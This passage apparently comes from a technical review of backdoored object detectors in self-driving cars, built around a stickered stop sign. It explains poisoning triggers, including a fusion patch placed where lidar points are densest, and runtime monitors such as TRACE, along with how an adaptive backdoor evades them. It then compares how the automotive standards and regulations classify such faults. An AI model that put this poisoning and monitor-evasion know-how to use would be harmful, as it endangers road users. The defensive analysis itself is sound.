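The researchers then designed a trigger for fusion. They used a patch of one solid colour, so that it did not matter which of its pixels the network used, and placed it where the lidar points were densest. This trigger reduced box sizes by 91% to 95% on all three networks. The attacker did not need lidar data during the attack, because a separate detector predicted the dense area from the camera image. These tests all used digitally altered images, so they do not show how well a real sticker would work.

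*Sensor Adversarial Traits* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar weakness with adversarial images, which fool a normally trained network. The paper's fusion network was vulnerable to attacks through the camera even though its lidar data showed the scene correctly.

Fusing sensor data inside one network does not guarantee protection, because training determines how much the network relies on each sensor. If the labels are poisoned, the network can learn to ignore the sensor that is right. Separate networks trained on separate data should be harder to compromise together, but none of these three studies tested this.

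The number of networks an attacker has to compromise also depends on how the car combines their outputs. If the car reacts when either of two networks reports an object, the attacker has to compromise both to hide a pedestrian, but only one to make the car brake for a pedestrian who is not there. If the car reacts only when both agree, the reverse is true. A majority vote among three networks protects against both attacks, as long as no two share the backdoor.

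### What a map can contradict

A car with a detailed map can compare the detector's output with the stop signs stored for each junction. If the map lists a sign and the detector reports none, the car can slow down or stop anyway. The sticker does not change the map, and the check works even if nobody knows the backdoor exists.

A map may lack new or temporary signs, so it cannot fully replace the detector. ASIL decomposition requires each element to satisfy the original requirement on its own, which a map could not do, so the map is better treated as a plausibility check. It can also list signs that have been removed. If 1% of its stop signs no longer exist and a car passes ten mapped stop signs per hour, the car will stop unnecessarily about once every ten hours.

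The cause of the backdoor may also affect the map. Map companies can use neural networks to find signs in images from survey vehicles or customers' cars. If they use the same detector, or one trained on the same labels, stickered signs will be missing from the map too. Entries from the road authority's records would avoid this problem.

Maps don't show pedestrians who are about to cross the road, so if a backdoor hides people under umbrellas, only another sensor or a differently trained network can contradict the camera. Lidar can show that something the size of a person is in the way, even if it cannot identify it. It is less useful for a stop sign, whose meaning depends on more than its position and shape. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), notes that checks against other sensors work mainly for tasks with a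 geometrical component, and that simple sensor signals cannot check a purely semantic task such as classification.

### Range checks and runtime monitors

Salay and Czarnecki count six methods in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 for detecting errors in a software architecture, including range checks, plausibility checks, external monitoring and diverse software. Machine learning researchers have added monitors that examine a network's inputs, internal values or outputs. The table applies the main types to the stop-sign backdoor.

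| Check | What it compares | What happens when the backdoor hides a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | Output values with permitted limits | It passes, because an empty list of signs is a valid output |
| Confidence threshold | The network's confidence with a minimum | A missing box has no confidence score to check |
| Consistency over time | Objects in successive frames | It can notice a sign that disappears, but not one the network never reported |
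| Out-of-distribution detector | The image with the training images | It may accept the sticker, because the training data contained it |
| Activation monitor | Internal values with those recorded in training | It may accept them for the same reason |
| Several networks | Their outputs with each other | It fails if they share the backdoor |

A wrong output with high confidence can pass some of these checks even when there is a box to examine. If the backdoor makes the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign with 99% confidence, the output passes both the range check and the confidence threshold. Ferreira and colleagues point out that networks can be wrong with high confidence, so their scores alone cannot reveal failures.

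An out-of-distribution detector looks for inputs unlike those in the training data. If engineers build it from the poisoned dataset, the 200 stickered signs count as normal. A detector built from separately collected data has a better chance of detecting the sticker, but may still miss it because a small sticker changes few pixels and the detector must also tolerate harmless stickers and dirt. Ferreira and colleagues warn more generally that familiar inputs can be dangerous and unfamiliar ones can be safe.

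Their survey sorts threats during operation into ordinary errors on familiar data, unknown kinds of object, shifts in the data and adversarial inputs. It has no separate category for backdoors. It also cites a comparison in which several monitors performed unsatisfactorily despite good results in their original papers.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a consistency monitor in a driving simulator. They required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector violated this requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of the violations. In one violation, a low sun hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor detected that a person it had been tracking had disappeared. The monitor raised no false alarms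 in 100 ordinary scenarios, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6%.

In both cases the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. A backdoor could produce the same kind of error. Yang and Wang did not test backdoors, but their results suggest when such a monitor could help. From far away, the sticker may be too small in the image to act as a trigger. In that case, the detector would report the sign at first and lose it as the car approaches, and the monitor could catch that disappearance. But the detector may miss a pedestrian under an umbrella from the first frame onward, which would leave the monitor nothing to track.

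### Detecting triggers on the road

A few methods look specifically for backdoor triggers in images while a detector is in use. Wang and colleagues point out that those made for whole-image classifiers assume one label per image, which does not suit object detectors.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, developed a method called TRACE. It alters each image in two ways and measures how the detector's output changes:

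- It blends the image faintly with about 30 different backgrounds. The confidence for an ordinary object varies with its surroundings, but the confidence for a false object created by a trigger stays almost constant.
- It pastes a picture of an easily recognised object at many positions. If a trigger is hiding objects nearby, the confidence for the pasted object drops sharply close to it.

The second test is needed because a vanished object leaves no output to examine. The researchers pasted in a stop sign because detectors recognise its uniform shape and colour almost anywhere. For the same reason, a real stop sign can look like a trigger in the first test, so TRACE compares such objects with reference pictures to avoid false alarms.

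The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with a trigger gets a higher suspicion score than one without. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Across seven attacks and three types of detector, TRACE averaged about 0.90 and the older methods between 0.46 and 0.66. This is the most direct evidence that a runtime monitor can detect backdoors in object detectors, but the tests used still images from public datasets and synthetic traffic signs.

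Using TRACE in a car would be difficult. The recommended settings require about 80 altered copies of each image, or 800 detector runs per second for a camera that records ten frames per second. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of those frames would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Finally, the stop-sign backdoor may react to the sticker only when it is on a stop sign, in which case a clean sign pasted nearby would look normal.

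An attacker who knows about TRACE can train a backdoor to avoid it. In one such test, the attack still made objects disappear 75% of the time, while TRACE's AUROC fell to 0.58. Zhang and colleagues consider their method resistant because evasion made the attacks weaker. But a backdoor that works 75% of the time and that TRACE can barely detect is still dangerous in a car at a junction.

Researchers also disagree about how triggers behave when an image changes. Abbasi and colleagues report that a backdoored detector's output often stays the same under alterations that would change a normal detector's output. *ODPure* (2026) relies on the opposite pattern. It creates several corrupted versions of an image, and ordinary objects keep reappearing across them while triggers show up in only some. The kind of alteration may explain the difference, since a faint new background leaves a sticker intact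 and a strong corruption can destroy it. A monitor designed for one pattern could miss a backdoor that follows the other.

*ODPure* uses its pattern to clean images so the detector can keep working. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) corrects a classifier's internal values as it runs, without changing its weights. The paper gives a sticker on a traffic sign as an example. The method starts with images that something else has already flagged, so it cannot protect a car whose monitor did not flag the sticker.

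### After a carmaker finds a backdoor

When a monitor raises an alarm, the car must respond within seconds. Yang and Wang describe three options: make a controlled stop, switch to a backup, or continue at a lower speed with more distance to other vehicles. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that the standard tacitly assumes a function is safe once it is switched off, which is not true of a car driving itself. Ferreira and colleagues add that emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway and that a human driver may not be able to take over quickly enough.

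One alarm does not prove a backdoor. If one car reports that a mapped stop sign is missing, somebody may have removed the sign. If every car with a certain network version misses the sign, but cars with a different network detect it, the carmaker has good reason to examine the images. Cars therefore need to record disagreements between the map and the network and send them to the carmaker, including those where nothing went wrong.

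Once engineers have confirmed a backdoor, they have to assume that every car with the same network weights is affected. The quickest measure is usually to restrict automated driving, either everywhere or on roads with stop signs. Preventing the function from starting is safer than switching it off at speed. If people can still drive the car themselves, they need to know that its sign detection is unreliable.

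The road authority can remove the stickers, and the carmaker can add the affected signs to the map, but only at places that somebody has identified. Publishing a description of the stickers would help drivers and road authorities find more of them, but potential attackers would also learn what to print.

To fix the network permanently, engineers have to find the bad labels or weights, retrain, and test the new network on signs with the sticker as well as on ordinary ones. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a repair method for detectors. Ordinary fine-tuning can be ineffective because an image contains many objects, and the others dilute the signal from the affected one. The method adds a term to the loss that raises the affected object's score for the correct class and lowers its scores for competing classes. The paper reports tests on three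 types of detector, with data that included traffic signs.

The retrained network needs a new safety assessment. The carmaker also has to check every other network that used the same data or weights, including any that builds the vehicle's maps or serves as the second channel.

Cars remain exposed until they receive the update. At the junction in the earlier example, about 1,900 cars a day missed the stickered sign. If 90% of them have the corrected network after two weeks, about 190 cars a day will still miss the sign unless the restriction stays in force for cars without the update.

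## Systematic fault, functional insufficiency or security attack

A carmaker that finds the stop-sign backdoor has to decide which standard applies, because each one calls for different work. The candidates are ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts the first two to AI. In Ward's tree of causes, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, ISO/SAE 21434 covers malicious actions, and ISO 21448 covers intended behaviour that is unsafe even when nothing is broken. A planted backdoor has no obvious place in the tree, because planting one is a malicious action that makes a network malfunction by teaching it the wrong behaviour.

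### Functional insufficiencies in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 distinguishes two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the engineers asked for. ISO gives the example of a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because its specification omits the sign. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's range or a processor's speed.

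The stop-sign backdoor does not fit the category of performance insufficiency well. The camera captures the stickered sign clearly, and a detector of the same design without the backdoor finds 192 of 200 such signs, so the technology can do the task. Insufficiency of specification describes the accidental version better, because the contractor's labelling rule was wrong and ISO counts requirements derived from the main specification as part of that specification. In the planted version, the labelling rule may have been correct and the attacker ignored it.

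ISO does not base the classification on this distinction. A table in the introduction to ISO 21448 assigns hazards caused by insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to that standard and hazards caused by faults of electrical and electronic systems to ISO 26262. The introduction acknowledges that the categories overlap: "One could interpret the functional insufficiencies addressed in this document as systematic faults." ISO treats them separately because they require different measures. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with deviations from it, while ISO 21448 examines whether the intended function is safe and whether the technology can deliver it.

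This decision divides work among engineers and does not settle whether an insufficiency is a kind of systematic fault. The backdoor fits ISO 26262 better under ISO's own reasoning, because the intended function, stopping at every stop sign in force, is safe and the detector deviates from it. However, the table points to ISO 21448 because the deviation is in an AI algorithm.

The choice matters most for what engineers may leave in the car. Under ISO 26262 they are expected to correct every systematic fault they find. Under ISO 21448 they reduce the remaining risk until it meets an acceptance criterion. Burton writes such a criterion for a learned system as

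P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

A and G are the input assumptions and output condition of Burton's contract, and AC is the lowest acceptable probability. Suppose AC is 99.999% for stop signs, and the sticker appears in one encounter in ten million. The backdoor lowers the probability on the left by at most 0.00001 percentage points, so a detector that exceeds the criterion by more than that will still meet it. Engineers who classified the backdoor as an insufficiency could therefore accept it under this criterion, even after finding it, as long as they believed the sticker would stay rare.

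ISO 21448 is stricter in another respect. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm (2026) warn in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* against assuming that a component without an ASIL is harmless. They analysed a hands-off driving function that might switch itself on in unsuitable conditions. Their ISO 26262 analysis gave the function no ASIL because the driver of a Level 2 car remains responsible. Their ISO 21448 analysis found a hazard rated S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, and one possible cause was a latent learning problem. If a stop-sign detector in a Level 2 car had no ASIL, few of the methods in ISO 26262 would apply even if its backdoor were called a systematic fault, but the carmaker would still have to assess the hazard under ISO 21448.

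### Triggering conditions and triggers

A functional insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. ISO defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made it misidentify the sign.

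A backdoor has the same structure, in which something outside the car activates a dormant weakness inside it. Traffic signs are part of the scene as ISO defines it, so a stop sign with a sticker can be a triggering condition. Most triggering conditions are not backdoor triggers, however. Low sun makes a sign hard for any camera to see, whereas the sticker affects only networks that learned to react to it.

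Engineers therefore look for functional insufficiencies and backdoors in different ways. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and much of the work is finding the unknown hazardous ones. Engineers can use their knowledge of optics, weather and traffic to choose tests, such as glare, fog, heavy rain and pedestrians with umbrellas. But that knowledge gives them no reason to try one sticker rather than another, because only the training labels connect the backdoor's trigger sticker to a missed sign.

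Another difficulty is that ISO 21448 does not apply to cybersecurity threats, and its definition of misuse excludes using a system with the intention to cause harm. If a road authority puts the sticker on a sign at a busy junction, the sticker is a triggering condition, but if an attacker puts an identical one there, ISO 21448 arguably no longer applies, even though the car misses the sign in both cases. ISO 26262 avoids this problem because its definition of a systematic fault does not depend on intent.

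*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) assigns sensor problems to the two safety standards by their origin. Hardware, calibration and software anomalies count as faults in the strict ISO 26262 sense, while environmental interference, such as fog, falls under ISO 21448. By that rule, the cause of a backdoor would fall under ISO 26262 and its trigger under ISO 21448. This is only an analogy, because the classification covers cameras, lidar and radar but not the networks that interpret their data.

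### Three kinds of error in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. A single element produces an output insufficiency when a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in it. For the stop-sign detector, the output insufficiency would be the missing box. According to its introduction, the document tailors ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for the system's functional insufficiencies.

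ISO's examples of AI elements include the trained model itself. On a plain reading, then, a trained model can have systematic errors as well as output insufficiencies, and a backdoor could be classed as either. Published applications of the scheme mostly classify a problem by where in the system it arises. In the road-sign example, Hawkins deals with errors caused by insufficiencies of the machine-learning component, and assumes that the project handles hardware failures and systematic faults "in the execution platform" elsewhere. Burton's 2022 causal model makes the same distinction. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating battery charge, also places AI models within the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 and recommends deciding at the start which parts of a system remain under ISO 26262.

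Under this rule, a program in the car that swaps the red and blue values of every pixel has a systematic fault, and a network that learned to ignore signs with stickers on them has a functional insufficiency. The rule is easy to apply because it follows the division of work between software engineers and machine-learning engineers. It works less well for a fault in the labelling software that deletes the bounding boxes around stickered signs, because this is an ordinary programming mistake that affects the car only through the learned weights.

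Hawkins's wording also leaves room to count a backdoor as a systematic fault. A requirement in the example calls for conformity with ISO 26262 to deal with random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults", which suggests that some systematic faults are not classic. A backdoor would be a good candidate. The example also takes the permissible number of missed stop signs from an analysis in line with ISO 26262 but then treats the misses as insufficiencies, so the two standards are hard to separate in a real project.

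The document's chapter on basic concepts has sections on the chain from cause to effect, root cause classes and classifying errors by their effect on safety. ISO describes the underlying causal model as a way to understand where functional insufficiencies come from. In Burton's version, limits in the training data or the network's design cause an insufficiency. An input then exposes it, and the wrong output becomes a safety failure if later processing does not compensate for it. Burton's examples of causes include insufficient knowledge of the possible inputs and a change in their distribution. Mislabelled pictures can count as a limit in the training data, but the examples do not include someone deliberately supplying wrong pictures.

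In its August 2024 draft, ISO divided the annex on the gaps in ISO 26262 between Part 4 (system-level development) and Part 6 (software), with most of the pages on software. By adapting Part 6, ISO accepts that some of it still applies to trained networks, which is evidence against the view that a learned error falls entirely outside ISO 26262.

One requirement that Hawkins lists applies well to backdoors: verification must provide confidence that the AI system has no unintended functionality or properties. For test cases, however, it refers engineers to the methods in the ISO 26262 software volume, which seldom reveal an unknown trigger.

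ISO/PAS 8800 has no clause or annex on data poisoning, and none of its headings mentions poisoning, backdoors or security, although the 172-page document may still mention the attack in passing. The nearest general concept is integrity, one of nine dataset properties that *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) takes from the document. Engineers could write a requirement against tampering as part of integrity. The paper gives detailed examples only for completeness and independence, and these concern honest mistakes, such as omitting night scenes or splitting neighbouring video frames between training and test data.

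### Threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434

ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), better known as ISO/SAE 21434, is a joint standard with the engineering society SAE International. *Connected and Exposed* (2025) describes it as the principal standard for managing cybersecurity risk over a vehicle's life, from design to decommissioning. Its central method is the threat analysis and risk assessment, which has five main steps:

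1. List the assets, meaning things such as the perception network's output whose compromise could cause harm.
2. Describe threat scenarios for each asset.
3. Rate the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy.
4. Work out the paths an attacker could take, and rate how feasible each one is.
5. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value, and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

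Attack feasibility replaces the failure probability used in hardware safety. It measures how hard an attack is, without predicting how often anyone will try it. This suits a planted backdoor, because the attacker decides how often to trigger it. An annex offers a points system for five factors, in which 13 points or fewer mean high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

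The table applies the points system to an attacker who adds altered pictures of stop signs to a public dataset. The ratings are invented.

| Factor | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | up to a month: 4 | up to a month: 4 | over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | proficient: 3 | expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | public: 0 | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | moderate: 4 | moderate: 4 | moderate: 4 |
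| Equipment | standard: 0 | standard: 0 | standard: 0 |
| Total | 14, medium | 11, high | 29, very low |

The first two analysts disagree slightly about the attacker's skill. The third counts the years before a car with a network trained on those pictures is on the road, reasoning that the attack succeeds only then. That is hard to justify, because an attacker who uploads the pictures and waits does no work in those years, but it shows that a scale designed for break-ins fits poorly with an attack that lies dormant in a dataset.

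*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* applies this method to perception networks and includes the poisoning scenario, in which an attacker uploads manipulated images to a training dataset. The paper rates the feasibility as high because injection is easy, rates the risk as high, and recommends monitoring the dataset's integrity. It rates the feasibility of fooling a normally trained network with a sticker as only medium, because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. A backdoor triggered by a sticker requires both steps, so its feasibility should be no higher than medium. A backdoor triggered by umbrellas requires only the poisoning, since other people supply the trigger.

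The authors acknowledge that they based these ratings on their own judgement, without incident data. Their list of assets also omits the training pipeline, which they consider unaffected by the limitations of neural networks, although poisoned images reach the car through that pipeline. The authors record the poisoning scenario under the network's behaviour instead, so a team that worked strictly from the list of assets could easily overlook it.

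Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, describes two follow-on projects to develop further guidance. One covers cybersecurity assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility, and the other covers verification and validation. Wooderson expected the first to be published in early 2026.

### Poisoning that happened before the contract

Under ISO/SAE 21434, a customer assesses whether a supplier can develop securely, and the two sign an agreement on who does which cybersecurity activity, much like the Development Interface Agreement in ISO 26262. For an off-the-shelf component, the customer gathers the available security information and judges whether it is enough for the intended use.

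Suppose somebody poisoned a university's public dataset in 2021, a camera supplier downloaded it in 2024, and a carmaker signed a contract with that supplier in 2025. The contract can require the supplier to examine its data, because the weights trained on that data are part of a product for the car, but it doesn't bind the attacker or the university. The resulting weakness is within the standard's scope even though the poisoning happened before the contract. If the carmaker learns of the backdoor after the cars are on sale, the rules on monitoring and handling vulnerabilities apply.

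So the standard covers early poisoning as a product risk, but only if an analyst thinks of training data as a way into the car. A dataset is not a vehicle component, so an analyst who starts with the car's wireless connections and diagnostic ports may never consider it. In *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"*, however, Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025) list training data poisoning as a possible attack on object detection in automated driving, and point out that the attacker does not need access to the algorithm.

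More specific advice on data supply chains comes from outside the car industry. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security*, a report by the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, covers where data come from, how people compromise them and how to preserve their integrity. A carmaker could include these integrity measures in its agreement with a supplier.

### Three backdoors under four documents

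The table covers the case where all three backdoors make the detector miss the same stickered stop signs. Its ISO 26262 entries are for a carmaker whose requirements include detecting every stop sign in force.

| Document | Deliberate poisoning of a public dataset | Accidental backdoor from a labelling rule | Backdoor inherited in purchased weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Systematic fault, but its methods rarely find it | Systematic fault; tracing the labelling rule may find it | Systematic fault; component evidence says little about the original data |
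| ISO 21448 | Looks like an AI insufficiency, but the scope excludes cybersecurity threats | Covered, with the sticker as the triggering condition | Covered if accidental, doubtful if planted |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Covered as an output insufficiency, without a clause on poisoning | Covered by the dataset life cycle | Covered in the finished network; the seller's data may escape the dataset rules |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Covered if the threat analysis includes training data | Covered only as a weakness that somebody could exploit | Covered by the supplier agreement, if there is one |

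Two standards cover the accidental backdoor. A carmaker could record it as a systematic fault and trace it to the labelling rule, or record it as a functional insufficiency and look for triggering conditions. Doing both takes extra work but does no harm, and ISO notes that engineers can draw on both standards when they work out requirements. The security team has little reason to look for this backdoor, since nobody attacked the data, but it becomes a security matter once someone notices the effect of the sticker.

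Safety and security standards both cover deliberate poisoning on paper, but both teams can still miss it. The safety engineers may leave it to the security team because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. The security team may analyse only the vehicle and its connections, and regard the quality of training data as the safety engineers' responsibility. Each team could then show an assessor that it followed its own standard.

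How a backdoor in purchased weights is classified depends on facts that the buyer often lacks. It is an attack if the seller planted it and an insufficiency if the seller's annotators made a mistake, but the weights can be identical in both cases. A contract with the seller gives the carmaker someone to ask. If the weights were downloaded for free, there may be nobody to sign an agreement, and the company that downloaded them must assess them alone. ISO's 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 lists transfer learning, which means starting from such weights, among its training safety measures, although it can also introduce backdoors.

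### The third edition of ISO 26262

The third edition could change these distinctions, but not soon. ISO's project record at the German standards institute DIN shows that work on Part 3 began on 21 October 2024 and that its working title has changed from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". The comment period for the second working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, the vocabulary volume, closed on 3 March 2026. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*, on production and operation, has also reached a second working draft.

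In January 2024, Ward expected publication in the fourth quarter of 2027. That date has since slipped to the second quarter of 2028, according to *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) by the consultancy Omnex, which lists a second draft for the fourth quarter of 2026 and the draft international standard for the fourth quarter of 2027.

*What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from the certification company UL, lists updates for artificial intelligence among the topics the standard needs to cover. However, the working draft of the new edition's vocabulary volume keeps the present scope of hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, so a backdoor would still have to qualify as a malfunction. The draft also states that other standards can complement the series. ISO/PAS 8800 may change too, as ISO has listed it as due for revision since 10 February 2026.

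### UN Regulation 155 and the EU AI Act

ISO standards are voluntary, but a company cannot sell a new model without type approval, the official confirmation that the model meets legal requirements. Wooderson and colleagues explain that UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity part of type approval in markets such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. The manufacturer must run a certified cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type and manage risks from suppliers. These requirements have applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024.

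The regulation has an annex of threats that manufacturers must consider, including corrupted software updates and manipulation of vehicle data. The original 2021 text has no entry for poisoned training data. A manufacturer that knows about the attack can hardly leave it out of a complete risk assessment, and the duty to manage supplier risks covers a camera system with a trained network. But the approval authority has no specific entry to check, and an accidental backdoor has no attacker for the assessment to describe. Wooderson and colleagues reported in 2025 that the UN's vehicle regulators were discussing rules for AI in vehicles but had not settled their content or date.

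The EU AI Act of 2024 is more explicit. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning and "model poisoning", the manipulation of pre-trained components. A draft European standard, *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, uses both terms and is meant to cover technical and organisational solutions. Together, the Act and the draft standard describe the first and third columns of the table better than any of the four automotive documents.

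For most cars, however, Article 15 does not apply directly. Under Article 2, only a few provisions of the Act apply to high-risk systems in products covered by certain older EU laws, including the regulation on type approval of motor vehicles. The Act instead amends that regulation to require the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts further vehicle rules on AI safety components. A carmaker will have a specific legal duty to guard its perception networks against poisoned data only when the Commission writes one into those rules.
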